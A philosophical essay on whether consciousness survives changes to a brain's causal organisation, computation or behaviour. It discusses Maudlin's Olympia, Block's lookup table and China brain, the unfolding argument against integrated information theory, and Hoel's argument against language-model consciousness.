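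Gidon and colleagues mention a similar device that Harry Frankfurt imagined in 1969. Somebody implants it in a man called Jones to ensure that he commits a certain immoral act, but Jones decides to do it on his own and the device never intervenes. Frankfurt held that Jones is responsible because he acted voluntarily, even though he could not have done otherwise. It is at least as natural to say that Jones was conscious while he acted.

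This answer also affects how to interpret the first step of the earlier experiment. A feedback clamp supplies only the difference between what a neuron receives now and what it received before. In a dark room, it would replace the signals from the participant's eyes and correct some noise, while the neurons of her cortex went on driving one another. Once light blocks her synapses, the clamp has to supply all of each neuron's input. So someone who thinks actual causal links matter has a good reason to say "yes" to the first step and "no" to the second, without supposing that synaptic chemistry is special.

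### Olympia

In the feedback replay, the parts still drive one another, but the system would no longer respond as the original would if its input were different. Maudlin had already designed a machine that keeps the right responses to other inputs even though its parts do not drive one another. He wanted to know how little a machine could do while still running a given program.

Maudlin starts with Klara, a clockwork computer whose memory is a row of water troughs, each either full or empty. Suppose that running a certain program on a certain pattern of troughs gives Klara a toothache. Maudlin notes the order in which she visits the troughs and rearranges them to match, so that her path runs straight from left to right. If she visits a trough more than once, he adds duplicates of it and joins them with pipes.

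Olympia begins as an arm that moves along the row, filling and emptying troughs just as Klara would have done. The arm's motion doesn't depend on what the troughs contain, so it isn't computing anything of interest. Maudlin then puts a float in each trough and connects it by a chain to a complete copy of Klara. A block of wood holds each copy still in the state Klara would have reached at that point. If a trough is wrongly full or wrongly empty, the float moves, the chain pulls out the block, and that copy takes over from the arm. For a run with states numbered 0 to 1,000, Olympia needs 1,002 copies.

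With the copies attached, Olympia would respond correctly to any contents of the troughs, so she is running the program. But if the troughs hold what Maudlin expects, no float moves and no copy stirs. Maudlin argues that the following claims can't all be true:

1. Running the right program on the right input is enough for a toothache.
2. Nothing has a toothache unless it is performing some nontrivial computation.
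3. Two systems that go through exactly the same physical activity over a period have the same experience during it.

The first claim implies that Olympia has a toothache when the copies are attached, and the second implies that the arm alone has none. But the activity is the same with and without the copies, so the third claim implies that the experience is the same too. Maudlin keeps the third claim and concludes that running a program can't be enough for experience.

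*Computation, consciousness, and "computation and consciousness"* (2018) points out that Maudlin's argument differs from the familiar worry that a rock might implement every program, since he assumes that the right counterfactuals rule out such cases. He argues instead that if computation depends on counterfactuals, experience can't depend on computation.

### Whether unused machinery can matter

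Maudlin supports his third claim by imagining smaller changes to the machine. Suppose someone hangs a thin piece of metal between the gears of each copy, touching nothing. The copies would now jam if a float released them, so Olympia no longer runs the program, and the toothache should stop. Or suppose the chains slowly rust. Olympia's toothache should end when they become too weak to pull out the blocks, although no chain has moved. Maudlin makes the same point about people. Suppose a synapse breaks between two recordings of someone's brain, having played no part in the activity of the first, and would have played none in the second. If the recordings match spike for spike, nobody would think the break had made the person unconscious during the second.

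Anaesthesia offers some support for this. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* cites the philosopher Colin Klein's observation that anaesthetics presumably work by stopping activity that would otherwise have happened, not by affecting neurons that would have stayed silent anyway. But an anaesthetic changes both what the brain does and what it could do, so it can't show which of the two matters. Chalmers, answering a related argument, said that it is hard to see how any physical property could give rise to experience, and that unused dispositions are no more puzzling than the others. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't make the rusting chain much easier to believe.

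A functionalist can also object that Olympia lacks the organisation of a brain. Chalmers's definition requires many components, each with its own states, whereas the arm replaces all of Klara at once. This is a good reply to Maudlin's version, but someone could rebuild Olympia neuron by neuron. A device that plays recorded spikes would replace each cell, with a dormant working neuron beside it that switches on if the incoming signals differ from the expected ones. This brain would have all the right components and respond properly to anything new, but only the playback devices would be active unless something unexpected happened.

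The table sets out the combinations.

| Case | Do the parts actually drive one another? | Would it respond properly to something new? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary brain | Yes | Yes |
| Scattered neurons with cartridges | No | No |
| Feedback replay under the matching light | Yes | No |
| Olympia with the expected troughs | No | Yes |

Someone who thinks only the counterfactuals matter has to say that Olympia is conscious and that the brain under feedback replay is not. The reverse seems much easier to believe, and is close to Maudlin's conclusion. He thinks the silicon brain may well be conscious, and that his argument does not count against a functionalism about the causes that actually produce behaviour. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* defends a condition of this kind, on which a counterfactual counts only if the component that carries it is active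 in producing the system's present state. This condition excludes both the recording and Olympia's sleeping copies.

It need not exclude most of a brain, even though most neurons are silent at any given moment. Unlike a blocked copy of Klara, a silent neuron is receiving signals and staying below its threshold, and what its neighbours do next depends partly on its silence.

The causal view needs an account of causation that doesn't reduce it to simple counterfactuals. Under the feedback replay, if neuron A had not fired, the device would have made neuron B fire anyway, so B's firing didn't depend on A's. We already accept causes like this in ordinary cases. If one person pushes a car while a friend stands ready to take over, the person pushing makes the car move, even though the friend would otherwise have moved it.

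### Bishop's clockwork robot

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, uses the gradual-replacement argument against the counterfactual requirement. He begins with a wheel, described by Alan Turing, that clicks round through three positions, q1, q2 and q3, unless someone applies a brake. With the brake off, its positions over six steps are q1, q2, q3, q1, q2, q3. A counter that passes through c1 to c6 has the same history if we label c1 and c4 as q1, c2 and c5 as q2, and c3 and c6 as q3. Following Putnam, Bishop argues that any open physical system, even a rock, can match any single run of a program in this way. The usual reply is that the counter wouldn't have stopped if someone had applied the brake.

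To answer it, Bishop imagines a robot, R1, whose program copies the organisation of a conscious being. R1 looks steadily at a red square and keeps reporting its colour. At each branch in the program, someone deletes the paths that R1 doesn't take. If there are two possible inputs at each of ten steps, the program starts with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible histories. The deletions leave only one, and the robot with this reduced program is called R2. If R1 sees bright red and R2 doesn't, some deletion must have changed the experience, even though the deleted instructions never ran. Bishop finds this implausible and concludes that R2 sees what R1 sees. He then infers that if a program could make R1 conscious, every open physical system would be conscious too, and he takes this as a reason to reject functionalism.

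The last inference seems hasty. Deleting instructions that never run leaves the ones that do, and these can keep doing the same work in the same machine. A rock does none of that work. Someone who holds the causal view could therefore agree that R2 still sees red without attributing any such experience to rocks.

Chalmers defended the counterfactual requirement instead. He replied that the deletions would gradually destroy the robot's beliefs and other cognitive states, so it would not end up as a rational being with false beliefs about its experience. Bishop had tried to block this reply by imagining that R1's camera store gets stuck on an image of the red square. R1 would then report red whatever was in front of it, though its experience would presumably stay the same. But a stuck camera affects only what reaches the program. R1 can still reason about what it receives, just as a blind person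 can still reason, whereas R2 can only repeat one run.

### Partial consciousness

Mallah's *The partial brain thought experiment* defends the counterfactual requirement in another way. Mallah treats Bishop's series as one that replaces the working parts of an artificial brain with dummy parts that only step through a fixed sequence. Mallah considers the dummies a distraction and finds it clearer to remove the working parts and feed the remaining brain exactly the signals they would have sent. Mallah argues that the brain's experience can't stay the same as the brain shrinks, and that it is implausible for the experience to vanish all at once. Mallah concludes that it becomes more and more partial.

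For example, an intact brain adding 23 and 45 thinks that the answer is 68 and that there was no need to carry the one. A partial brain might handle only the tens, and think of a two, a four and a six, and also that there was no need to carry. It doesn't know that three plus five is eight, but it receives the usual signals, so nothing seems to be missing, and it believes that it has added two-digit numbers.

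This describes the replacement of whole parts well, but it fits Bishop's own version less well, because deleting unused instructions need not remove any particular part. Every component of the robot might lose some of its possible responses and keep others, so it is unclear which piece of the experience of red should go first. Mallah allows that what remains might also grow fuzzier. That would help here, but it brings back something close to the fading that the proposal was meant to replace.

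Mallah also thinks Chalmers's reply to Bishop fails in some intermediate cases. Suppose surgeons replace a patient's visual neurons, one at a time, with devices that play back recorded spikes while she looks at a red apple. The rest of her brain works normally and receives its usual signals, so it is hard to say she has lost her beliefs. She sincerely believes that she sees bright red. If the devices support no experience, she is awake and rational but wrong that she sees anything at all. The fading qualia argument depends on the claim that such people are impossible under the laws of nature.

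A functionalist could say that she still sees red. Chalmers's principle is compatible with this, since it allows a different organisation to have the same experience. But the surgeons can continue until her whole brain consists of players. If she is still conscious then, her experience doesn't depend on organisation in the way functionalists believed.

The alternative is to accept that she is mistaken and attribute the mistake to damage. If someone swaps the apple for a lime, she will go on reporting red, whereas Joe, with his half-silicon brain, would notice the lime at once. Chalmers's argument covers only functional isomorphs, so this difference means that it doesn't strictly commit him to saying that recordings are conscious. But while nobody touches the apple, her error is as complete as the one Chalmers thought Joe couldn't make. A functionalist who accepts her error can't rule out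 the same error in Joe just because it would be strange. The remaining reason to rule it out is that Joe's brain passes every functional test, which will persuade only people who already think that passing those tests is enough for experience.

Mallah accepts this consequence. An opponent of functionalism can say that only the living part of a half-silicon brain is conscious, so that experience becomes partial as chips replace neurons and nobody notices. This concession doesn't threaten Mallah's functionalism, which rests on other reasons. It is a bigger problem for Chalmers, who meant the fading qualia argument to persuade property dualists too.

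## Keeping the behaviour and changing everything inside

If recordings replace a patient's visual neurons, the patient will keep reporting red when someone swaps the apple for a lime. A better device would respond correctly to limes and everything else, even if nothing inside it resembled the neurons it replaced. It would preserve how signals leaving the visual cortex depend on those entering it, including what the outputs would have been for different inputs, but it would lose the organisation in between.

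### A gadget for the visual cortex

In *What Is a Mind?*, Zuboff imagines replacing someone's visual cortex with a gadget of wires and transistors that sends the rest of the brain exactly the impulses the cortex would have sent. The areas that handle speech, movement and thought therefore do what they would have done anyway. Zuboff concludes that things must look the same to this person, because he thinks it absurd that they could look different to someone who could not possibly say, do or think anything about the difference.

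In another version, a surgeon secretly replaces only the left half of the cortex, which handles the right side of the visual field. The left side of a page would then look normal and the right side would look strange or be missing, yet the person would compare the two sides and find them alike. In stories about inverted qualia, by contrast, every colour usually switches at once, in memory and imagination as well as in sight, so the person has nothing to compare the new colours with.

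Some real patients seem to behave just as absurdly. After damage to the connections between the visual cortex and the speech areas, they may say they are blind, or describe something that isn't there, while they reach for objects by sight. Zuboff answers that what these patients say no longer matches what they can do by sight, which anyone can observe, whereas the gadget leaves every ability unchanged.

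Zuboff's argument has the same weakness as Chalmers's argument about Joe. We know the person will report normal vision only because Zuboff defined the gadget that way, and Schwitzgebel's simple model of introspection explains how such a report could be false. Someone who agrees with Lamme that activity in the visual areas is itself the experience can say that the gadget sends the right signals without producing any visual experience.

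Zuboff has a theory that rules this out. A drawing of a transparent cube can be seen as facing either of two ways, and he suggests that seeing it one way consists of being ready to trace a particular side as the front, to imagine objects resting on that face, and so on. On this view, activity in the visual cortex counts as seeing only because of its effects on such responses, just as a piece of wood counts as a pawn only because of its role in a game. This is plausible for the cube, but a reader who doubts that seeing a colour or having a headache consists of readiness to respond will not find the gadget case absurd.

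### Enlarging the gadget

Zuboff thinks that a gadget could replace only some parts of the brain. He imagines an empty shell that gives off random impulses which, by enormous luck, are the right ones. If the shell replaces the visual cortex, he thinks the person's experience stays the same, because the rest of the brain responds as usual. If it replaces the whole brain, the body still walks and talks normally, but no mental functions are left and there is no mind. If it replaces one hemisphere, the other hemisphere still experiences the whole visual field, and the shell experiences nothing. Zuboff would replace a whole brain neuron by neuron, to avoid removing or merging any of its functions.

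The same problem arises for devices that work reliably. Suppose each device stores a list of the right outputs for every history of inputs. A brain made of 86 billion such devices, one for each neuron, is a functional isomorph of the original at the grain of neurons. Someone could merge two neighbouring devices into one with a longer list, which would remove the connection between them without changing anything outside them. Repeating this would eventually leave a single list connecting the sensory nerves to the motor nerves. The behaviour would be the same, but the brain's organisation would be gone.

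### Block's lookup table

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine designed to pass the Turing test by looking up stored replies. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. For every sentence the judge might type first, a team of programmers stores one sensible reply, perhaps the one that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. For every sentence the judge might type next, they store another, and so on for an hour's conversation. The machine only has to match the conversation so far to a branch of this tree and print the reply stored there.

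The machine can respond sensibly to anything the judge types, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block compares the machine to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The games are brilliant, but they are no evidence that the person in the middle can play chess.

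Block estimated that there might be 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words, and that an hour's conversation might contain a hundred sentences. That makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. The tree is smaller, because only the judge's fifty sentences create new branches. After n exchanges, the number of replies it must hold is about

N(n) = (10¹⁵)ⁿ = 10¹⁵ⁿ.

| Exchanges so far | Replies the tree must hold for the next step |
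| --- | --- |
| 1 | 10¹⁵ |
| 2 | 10³⁰ |
| 5 | 10⁷⁵ |
| 6 | 10⁹⁰ |
| 50 | 10⁷⁵⁰ |

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so the programmers would run out of atoms by the sixth exchange, about seven minutes into the hour. A robot with eyes would need far more atoms. Block imagines Martians whose eyes send the brain pictures of black and white dots. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹⁰, possible pictures of 100 by 100 dots, so a list of responses to every picture a single glance could produce would be longer than the whole hour's tree.

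The computer scientist Stuart Shieber argues against Block that no memorising machine could pass the Turing test (*In Support of Behavioral Tests of Intelligence*, 2015). Block's reply to such objections is that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. This reply works against someone who defines intelligence by behaviour, but less well against a claim about the laws of nature, such as the claim that any system with a certain kind of behaviour would in fact be conscious. Those laws may rule out the machine that would serve as the counterexample.

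### Why most functionalists deny it a mind

Block's argument concerned intelligence, meaning thought or reason. Most functionalists would also deny that the machine is conscious. On Chalmers's definition, a brain's organisation involves many components, each with its own states. When someone with a headache hears a dog bark, one set of neurons responds to the head and another to the dog, and together they affect what the person does next. The only thing that changes in Block's machine is its place in the tree. No part of the machine is in a state that corresponds to the headache, so there is no such state to combine with a response to the bark.

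Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but blames its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. Pelczar discusses three proposals about what is wrong with the inner processes. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson object that because the programmers wrote everything in advance, the machine's earlier states don't shape its later ones in the right way. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that the task of intelligence is to avoid searches that grow exponentially. Jens Kipper ties intelligence to data compression, which the table doesn't do.

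Pelczar rejects all three. His version of the machine, which he calls Blockhead, is a computer that replaces a brain and communicates by radio with the body's nerves. It runs a workbook of spreadsheets. Each row lists a possible state of the sense organs, the response to send to the muscles, and the number of the sheet to open next. Blockhead's earlier states therefore do affect its later ones. With only one sheet, it would respond to a stranger's face the same way every time, but with enough sheets, meeting the stranger leads to a sheet on which the same face gets a greeting.

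Pelczar answers the objection that everything was written in advance by arguing that he would still have had a mind even if a demon had written down all his possible brain states before he was born. He thinks efficiency and compression are irrelevant, because a mind that uses more resources than necessary is still a mind. Human brains are probably not the most efficient possible either.

These replies are strong against the faults Pelczar considers, but they don't answer the complaint about the missing headache. The demon's list sits beside a brain with many interacting parts. Pelczar also imagines the demon moving the brain from each state to the next, which brings the two cases closer, but the brain still has a pattern of activity at each moment that Blockhead's open spreadsheet lacks.

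### Pelczar's spreadsheet and the dancing qualia

Pelczar also gives positive reasons for his view. Natural selection favoured brains mainly for how they make bodies respond to the world, and also for cognitive abilities such as memory and planning. He infers that a cognitive ability is a pattern of inputs and outputs. Mainstream functionalists can answer that thinking is how brains produce useful behaviour, not just the fact that they produce it. Pelczar accepts that they can say this, but says they have given no good reason for it.

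Pelczar identifies cognition with relations between a brain's input surface and its output surface, so a brain in a vat can still have beliefs. This has a strange result in a case he calls Nestor. Someone surrounds your living brain with devices that translate signals, so that the whole assembly responds to a body just as Jackie Chan's brain would. Pelczar says there are now two thinkers, one inside the other. The inner one has your beliefs and is wrong about nearly everything around it, and the outer one thinks as Chan does.

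For consciousness, Pelczar adapts the dancing qualia argument, in which a switch alternates between two circuits and nobody notices a change. His subject, Blocky, has a brain exactly like yours except that a workbook does the job of the visual cortex. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that Blocky's visual experience differs from yours, or that he has none.
2. A switch exchanges his workbook for your visual cortex, so it changes his experience.
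3. The switch doesn't affect how his brain's outputs depend on its inputs, so it doesn't change his beliefs.
4. He therefore believes that his experience is steady while it changes dramatically.
5. The laws of nature don't allow a sane and sober person to be so badly mistaken.
6. So the switch doesn't change his experience. After the exchange his brain is physically like yours, so his experience must have been like yours from the start.

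Pelczar thinks that similar arguments cover the other senses, and concludes that a complete Blockhead would have the experience of an ordinary human being.

Chalmers also denies that a lookup table has a mind, so he would presumably like to keep his own version of the argument and reject this one. That is difficult while the replacement is limited to the visual cortex, because in both versions the rest of the brain receives the same signals whichever way the switch is set. Chalmers could say that Blocky's beliefs about colour partly consist of activity in the visual cortex and so change with it, but a biological naturalist could then say the same about silicon. He could also say that Blocky is wrong because his visual system is abnormal, but Blocky can tell a lime from an apple and reasons perfectly well. If Blocky can be wrong about whether he sees anything at all, it is hard to insist that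 Joe can't be.

Chalmers's better option is to accept that Blocky sees, since his principle allows a system with a different organisation to have the same experience. He can then object when the workbook replaces the whole brain. While it replaces only the visual cortex, the rest of the ordinary brain is still there to hold the belief that nothing has changed. Once the whole brain has been replaced, step 3 depends entirely on Pelczar's view that cognition is a matter of inputs and outputs. If the workbook has no beliefs, it has no false ones, so it could lack experience without any absurdity.

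So Chalmers can accept the argument about Blocky without accepting that Blockhead is conscious. He still has to say what happens in between, as surgeons gradually merge more of the brain into fewer lists. He could give the answer he gave Bishop, that beliefs disappear along with experience, so nobody ends up rational but mistaken. He would then have to accept that a being's thoughts can fade away while it still discusses philosophy as well as ever.

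### Unfolding a network

A computer scientist can also make a much more modest change to a network's wiring and keep its behaviour. A recurrent network contains loops, so a unit's activity can affect that same unit later, while signals in a feedforward network travel in only one direction. *The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) relies on theorems showing that either kind of network, if large enough, can approximate any input-output function as closely as one likes.

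The conversion is easy to do by hand for a small network. Take two units, A and B, that start switched off. At each step, A switches on if the input x is on or if B was on one step earlier, and B copies what A did one step earlier:

A(t) = x(t) or B(t−1)

B(t) = A(t−1)

Suppose the input is on at the first step and off afterwards. The pulse passes back and forth between the two units, so over five steps A's output is on, off, on, off, on. When the input is off, A and B are two switches that copy each other, which is the example that had a φ of 1 in integrated information theory.

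To unfold the network, we make five copies of each unit, one for each step. The third copy of A receives the third input and a signal from the second copy of B, the fourth copy of B receives a signal from the third copy of A, and so on. The outputs are still on, off, on, off, on, and they match the original's for any other five inputs. But no signal returns to a unit it came from, so φ is now 0. The unfolded network has ten units instead of two. Unfolding an hour of a human brain's activity in steps of a millisecond would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ units, but the result would still be far smaller than Block's tree.

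Doerig and colleagues use this to attack what they call causal structure theories, on which consciousness depends on how a system's parts interact. Integrated information theory is one. Lamme's theory, which requires feedback between brain areas, is another. The argument has four premises:

1. The science of consciousness relies on physical measurements, which ultimately go back to people's reports.
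2. Every recurrent system has a feedforward equivalent with the same inputs and outputs.
3. No experiment can distinguish the two without measuring what goes on inside them.
4. Measurements of what goes on inside can't show which one is conscious, because how inner activity relates to consciousness is what researchers are trying to discover.

Suppose surgeons replace the part of a woman's brain that processes sound with a feedforward implant. She says the rain sounds lovely, and she does as well as before in every hearing test. If someone who holds that conscious experience requires feedback accepts that she consciously hears the rain, their theory is false. If they deny it, no experiment could show who is right, and Doerig and colleagues conclude that the theory is then outside science.

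They also run the argument in the other direction. Inserting a highly integrated network into a feedforward one, then adding layers that cancel its effect on the output, can make φ as high as one likes without changing the behaviour. With the right insert, one could build a system that reports seeing a picture of a cat while, according to integrated information theory, it is smelling ham. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) gives the same explanation for the difficulty: the process that is supposed to produce consciousness need not go with any particular behaviour.

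Doerig and colleagues think global workspace theory escapes the unfolding argument, because a feedforward network can also broadcast information by copying it from layer to layer, where other processes can read it. They seem right about unfolding. But Block's table would produce the same reports without broadcasting anything, so a supporter of the theory who denies that the table is conscious faces the same choice, as does any functionalist who cares about what happens between input and output. The reasoning ultimately leads to Pelczar's position or to behaviourism.

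### Replies from integrated information theory

Supporters of integrated information theory already accepted that a feedforward system could behave like a conscious one without having any experience, and they reject the demand that behaviour should decide whether a system is conscious. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) proposes to judge the theory by how well it explains the one case we are sure of, our own experience and our own brain. Practical estimates of φ are high in people who are awake and low in people in a coma or slow-wave sleep. If the theory keeps succeeding in such cases, its supporters say, we can extend it to systems whose reports we have no independent reason to trust.

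Doerig and colleagues explain these results differently. Integrating information is efficient for a brain that has to fit inside a skull, so φ would be high in waking people even if it had nothing to do with experience. In a later paper, Herzog, Schurger and Doerig argued that appeals to first-person experience can't rescue the theory, because someone with a feedforward brain would make the same appeal just as confidently.

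Marius Usher raised a different objection in 2021, that the two kinds of network are equivalent only while they are undamaged. The small example supports this. The original network gives on, off, off, off, off if unit B is destroyed, while the unfolded network gives on, off, on, off, off if only the fourth copy of B is destroyed. Doerig and colleagues had already said that stimulating a brain with electrodes or magnetic pulses just adds inputs, which a larger feedforward network could be built to handle. That may be true of stimulation, but removing part of a network is not obviously an input to it.

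The appeal to ordinary human brains is a reasonable reply, since the claim that a feedforward brain would be conscious is as hard to test as the claim that it wouldn't. But Lamme's theory and integrated information theory could agree about every healthy human brain and disagree about an artificial one, and evidence from humans would not show which is right. The hearing implant is also a problem for this reply because it is in a human being, so supporters of the theory have to disregard what a healthy, intelligent woman says about the rain.

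### Substitution in general

Kleiner and Hoel treat unfolding as one example of a substitution, a change to a system's internal workings that leaves its reports the same. Their argument that such substitutions refute a theory therefore applies well beyond integrated information theory. If internal workings and reports can vary independently, a substitution exists for every possible report, so a theory's supporters can avoid refutation only by saying that no report leads to a correct inference.

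Kleiner and Hoel argue that scientists in other fields avoid this problem because they can separately measure the two things a theory connects. Physicists, for example, can measure the motion of molecules with one instrument and temperature with another. In consciousness research, the brain's physical state determines both the scan and the report, and the data include no separate measurement of the experience itself.

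The comparison is less helpful than it looks, because molecules also determine what a thermometer shows. The readings of a thermometer built to always show 20 degrees would conflict with the theory of heat in most rooms, and physicists would discard the thermometer. A supporter of integrated information theory can likewise treat an unfolded brain's reports as readings from an instrument that no longer responds to what it is supposed to measure.

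Kleiner and Hoel object to a strict version of this reply, on which only human reports count as evidence, because an octopus's reaction to an injury would then be no evidence of whether it was in pain. The strict version might not remove the problem either, since researchers can alter human brains with magnetic pulses, and some alterations might change what a theory predicts without changing what the person says. They also doubt that supporters of integrated information theory can avoid experiments by deriving the theory from experience alone, since the general features of experience don't single out one set of equations. A less strict reply would be to trust octopuses' reactions but distrust systems built specifically to reproduce someone else's answers. This has some appeal, but its supporters would need to explain why being built for that purpose makes a system's reports worthless.

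### Hoel's argument about language models

Hoel (2026), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, applies the substitution argument to systems like the original GPT-4, whose connections stay fixed once training is over. The argument was first published in December 2025. It has five steps:

1. Take a language model M. A wide enough feedforward network N with one hidden layer can give the same responses, and so can a lookup table L.
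2. Nothing happens inside L that could interest a theory of consciousness. A theory on which L is conscious could depend only on L's responses. Hoel calls such a theory trivial, because the responses are also the evidence, so prediction and evidence could never conflict.
3. A theory on which M is conscious, if it is not trivial, must therefore depend on something that M has and L lacks, such as many layers.
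4. The responses stay the same from M to N to L while this property changes. The theory then makes different predictions on the same evidence, and Hoel counts it as falsified.
5. So any theory on which M is conscious is either trivial or false. If the true theory of consciousness is neither, M is not conscious.

Hoel argues that functionalist theories face the same problem. Every computable function has a shortest program that computes it. One can replace any program a functionalist thinks is conscious with the shortest program that computes the same function, and the outputs won't change.

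The argument seems to count against human consciousness as well. Hoel responds by appealing to continual learning. If you ask someone the same question twice, the second answer may differ because hearing the question the first time changed their brain. A fixed table that takes only the question as input must give the same answer both times, apart from randomness, so it can't substitute for a person in an experiment that tests learning. A theory based on learning isn't trivial either, because people can learn something that doesn't show in their behaviour until later.

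Hoel adds that the learning can never pause while someone is conscious. If it did, a fixed system could substitute for the person during the pause, and the old problem would return. He suggests that every experience may have to leave a trace to be an experience at all.

A language model also seems to learn during a conversation, since it can use a name it was told ten minutes ago. Hoel replies that the model itself hasn't changed. Each new input includes the whole conversation so far, and the same model would respond in the same way to the same transcript at any time. He leaves open whether a model might be conscious during training, and thinks that if continual learning were added, his disproof of consciousness would no longer apply, but this wouldn't show that the model was conscious.

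The weakest point is step 4. A theory on which M is conscious and L is not is wrong only if L's responses are good evidence that L is conscious. But step 2 gave reasons to think that L is not conscious, whatever it says. If those reasons are good, the theory is right about L. Hoel wants evidence that doesn't presuppose any theory, and says that anyone who trusts M's responses but not L's needs an independent reason for the difference. That is a fair demand, but failing to meet it would only leave us not knowing whether M is conscious, which is weaker than a disproof.

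Step 5 needs the assumption that the true theory of consciousness is testable and not trivial. Hoel acknowledges this, and says that without it the conclusion is only that no testable, non-trivial theory counts language models as conscious. It might be impossible to establish the facts about consciousness by experiment, in which case a language model could be conscious without anyone being able to show it.

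Pelczar's workbook is a problem for the claim about learning. Its cells never change, but because it keeps track of which sheet is open, it can respond differently to the same face on Monday and Tuesday, so by Hoel's definition it is not a static system. With enough sheets, it could reproduce everything that a person would learn in a lifetime. If changing sheets counts as learning, a theory based on learning alone seems to imply that Blockhead may be conscious. If it doesn't, Blockhead is a substitute that behaves like a learner without being one, and the theory faces the same objection as the others. Hoel acknowledges that he has ruled out only static substitutes, and suggests that other kinds may be impossible for learners, for example because nobody could list every possible history.

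The line between a system's memory and its input is also unclear. A computer running a language model usually stores the results of processing the earlier conversation and reuses them for the next message. If these stored results are part of the system, the system changes with every sentence. If they are not, someone could ask why the short-term activity that lets a person follow a conversation should count as part of the person's system. Hoel can require more lasting changes, but patients sedated with midazolam sometimes talk with their doctors during a procedure and remember nothing of it afterwards, and few people would conclude that they were not conscious.

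## Choosing which properties matter to consciousness

The six kinds of change discussed so far each keep some of a brain's properties and lose others. In the table below, causal organisation means that the parts physically drive one another in the original pattern. Computation means the steps a system takes from its inputs to its outputs, whatever carries them out. Behaviour means how signals leaving the brain depend on those entering it.

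| Change | History | Living tissue | Firing pattern | Causal organisation | Computation | Behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact copy | Lost | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Chips, neuron by neuron | Partly kept | Lost | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Digital simulation | Lost | Lost | As numbers | Disputed | Kept | Kept |
| Replay with synapses blocked | Kept | Kept | Kept | Lost | Lost | One episode only |
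| Unfolded network | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost | Kept |
| Lookup table | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost | Kept |

Nobody can rank these changes from mildest to most drastic without first deciding which properties matter. One change is milder than another on every count only if it keeps everything the other keeps and something more. By this standard, chips are milder than a simulation, and a simulation is milder than a lookup table. But a replay keeps the tissue and loses the causal organisation, while chips do the reverse, so neither is milder than the other. Even an exact copy isn't milder than a replay on every count, because only the replay keeps the patient's own neurons.

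If six properties were independent, they could combine in 2⁶ = 64 ways. Many of those combinations are impossible, because a system with a brain's causal organisation also has the brain's computation and behaviour.

### The nation of China

A thought experiment can also change too many properties at once. *The China Brain* (Block, 1978) starts with a robot that has a human-looking body and a hollow head full of little men. Lights inside the head show incoming signals from the senses, buttons send signals to the muscles, and a card on the wall shows a letter. Each man follows a single rule. For example, if the card shows G and light 17 comes on, one man presses button 191 and changes the card to M. Together, the rules form a machine table, a complete list of what you would do and what state you would go into next for each input and present state.

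In the larger version of Block's thought experiment, a billion people in China replace the little men. They use two-way radios to run the body for an hour, while satellites display the letter that marks the current machine state. A functionalist who thinks the right machine table is enough for a mind has to say the nation has your experiences. Block finds this absurd enough that functionalists should give a good reason for believing their theory.

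Block admits that intuitions about such cases are suspect, since a lump of grey tissue doesn't seem likely to have experiences either. He answers that we know from our own case that brains can have experiences, but we have no such knowledge about nations.

This is a fair reply, but the case is badly controlled. The nation is much larger and slower than a brain, and its parts have minds of their own. Each of these three features can be changed or left alone, which gives 2³ = 8 possible versions, and Block asks for a verdict only on the one that changes all three. A reader who is sure that the nation feels nothing can't tell which feature is responsible.

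Better-chosen versions of Block's thought experiment would help show which property readers object to. Someone could spread 86 billion simple radio relays across a country, which would keep the system large and slow but use parts without minds. Or they could fill a skull with tiny people who work as fast as neurons, which would keep the parts that have minds but restore the normal size and speed. A reader who doubts that the skull full of people is conscious, but has no such doubt about the relays, is objecting to parts that think. Block himself gives a reason to disregard speed. We might meet beings who seem almost motionless until time-lapse films show them talking to one another, and it would be odd to deny that they have minds because they are slow.

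Another uncontrolled difference matters more to functionalists. The satellites show only one letter at a time, so the whole nation has a single state, whereas a brain has billions of neurons, each in its own state. Pelczar's Blockhead is similar, with its open spreadsheet playing the same role as Block's letter. By Chalmers's definition, the nation isn't a functional isomorph of a brain at the level of individual neurons, and a functionalist who requires that level of detail can agree that the nation has no experience.

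The Chinese nation argument also uses too few people. *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (Sayan, 1987) reports Paul and Patricia Churchland's argument that an adequate machine table for a mind would need at least 10³⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ people. That is about the number of patterns that the roughly hundred million light-sensitive cells in a human retina could form if each were either on or off. A billion people with radios therefore couldn't implement the table. If each person instead simulated one neuron, 86 billion would be enough, or about ten times the world's population. That version is much easier to compare with a brain made of chips.

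### What laboratory contrasts can teach

Richmond thinks philosophers should hold thought experiments to the same standards as laboratory work. Biologists have learned how frogs catch flies by showing the frogs cardboard shapes. A frog will snap at almost anything small that moves like an insect, so it can't be relying on a fly's other features. This conclusion holds as long as the frog uses the same process to respond to the cardboard as it does to flies.

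Richmond applies this reasoning to Swampman. Suppose one laboratory studies Davidson and another studies Swampman, and the scientists can't tell which of the two they have. If both explain their subject's memory and navigation equally well, the explanations don't depend on evolutionary history. Richmond concludes that we shouldn't define mental representation, as cognitive scientists use the term, by that history.

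An experimenter who removes something and sees no effect has to rule out two other explanations. Another part may have taken over its work, as sometimes happens after brain damage, or the experimenter may have added something by accident. Richmond describes a study of depth perception in which people seemed to manage without the cues that come from having two eyes, but the images turned out to contain accidental cues that a single eye could use.

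A lookup table could reproduce a person's behaviour without the brain's organisation, but only because a gigantic list would produce the behaviour instead. We therefore can't infer that the organisation does nothing in an ordinary brain. The nation of China thought experiment has a different problem, because replacing neurons with citizens also adds a billion minds.

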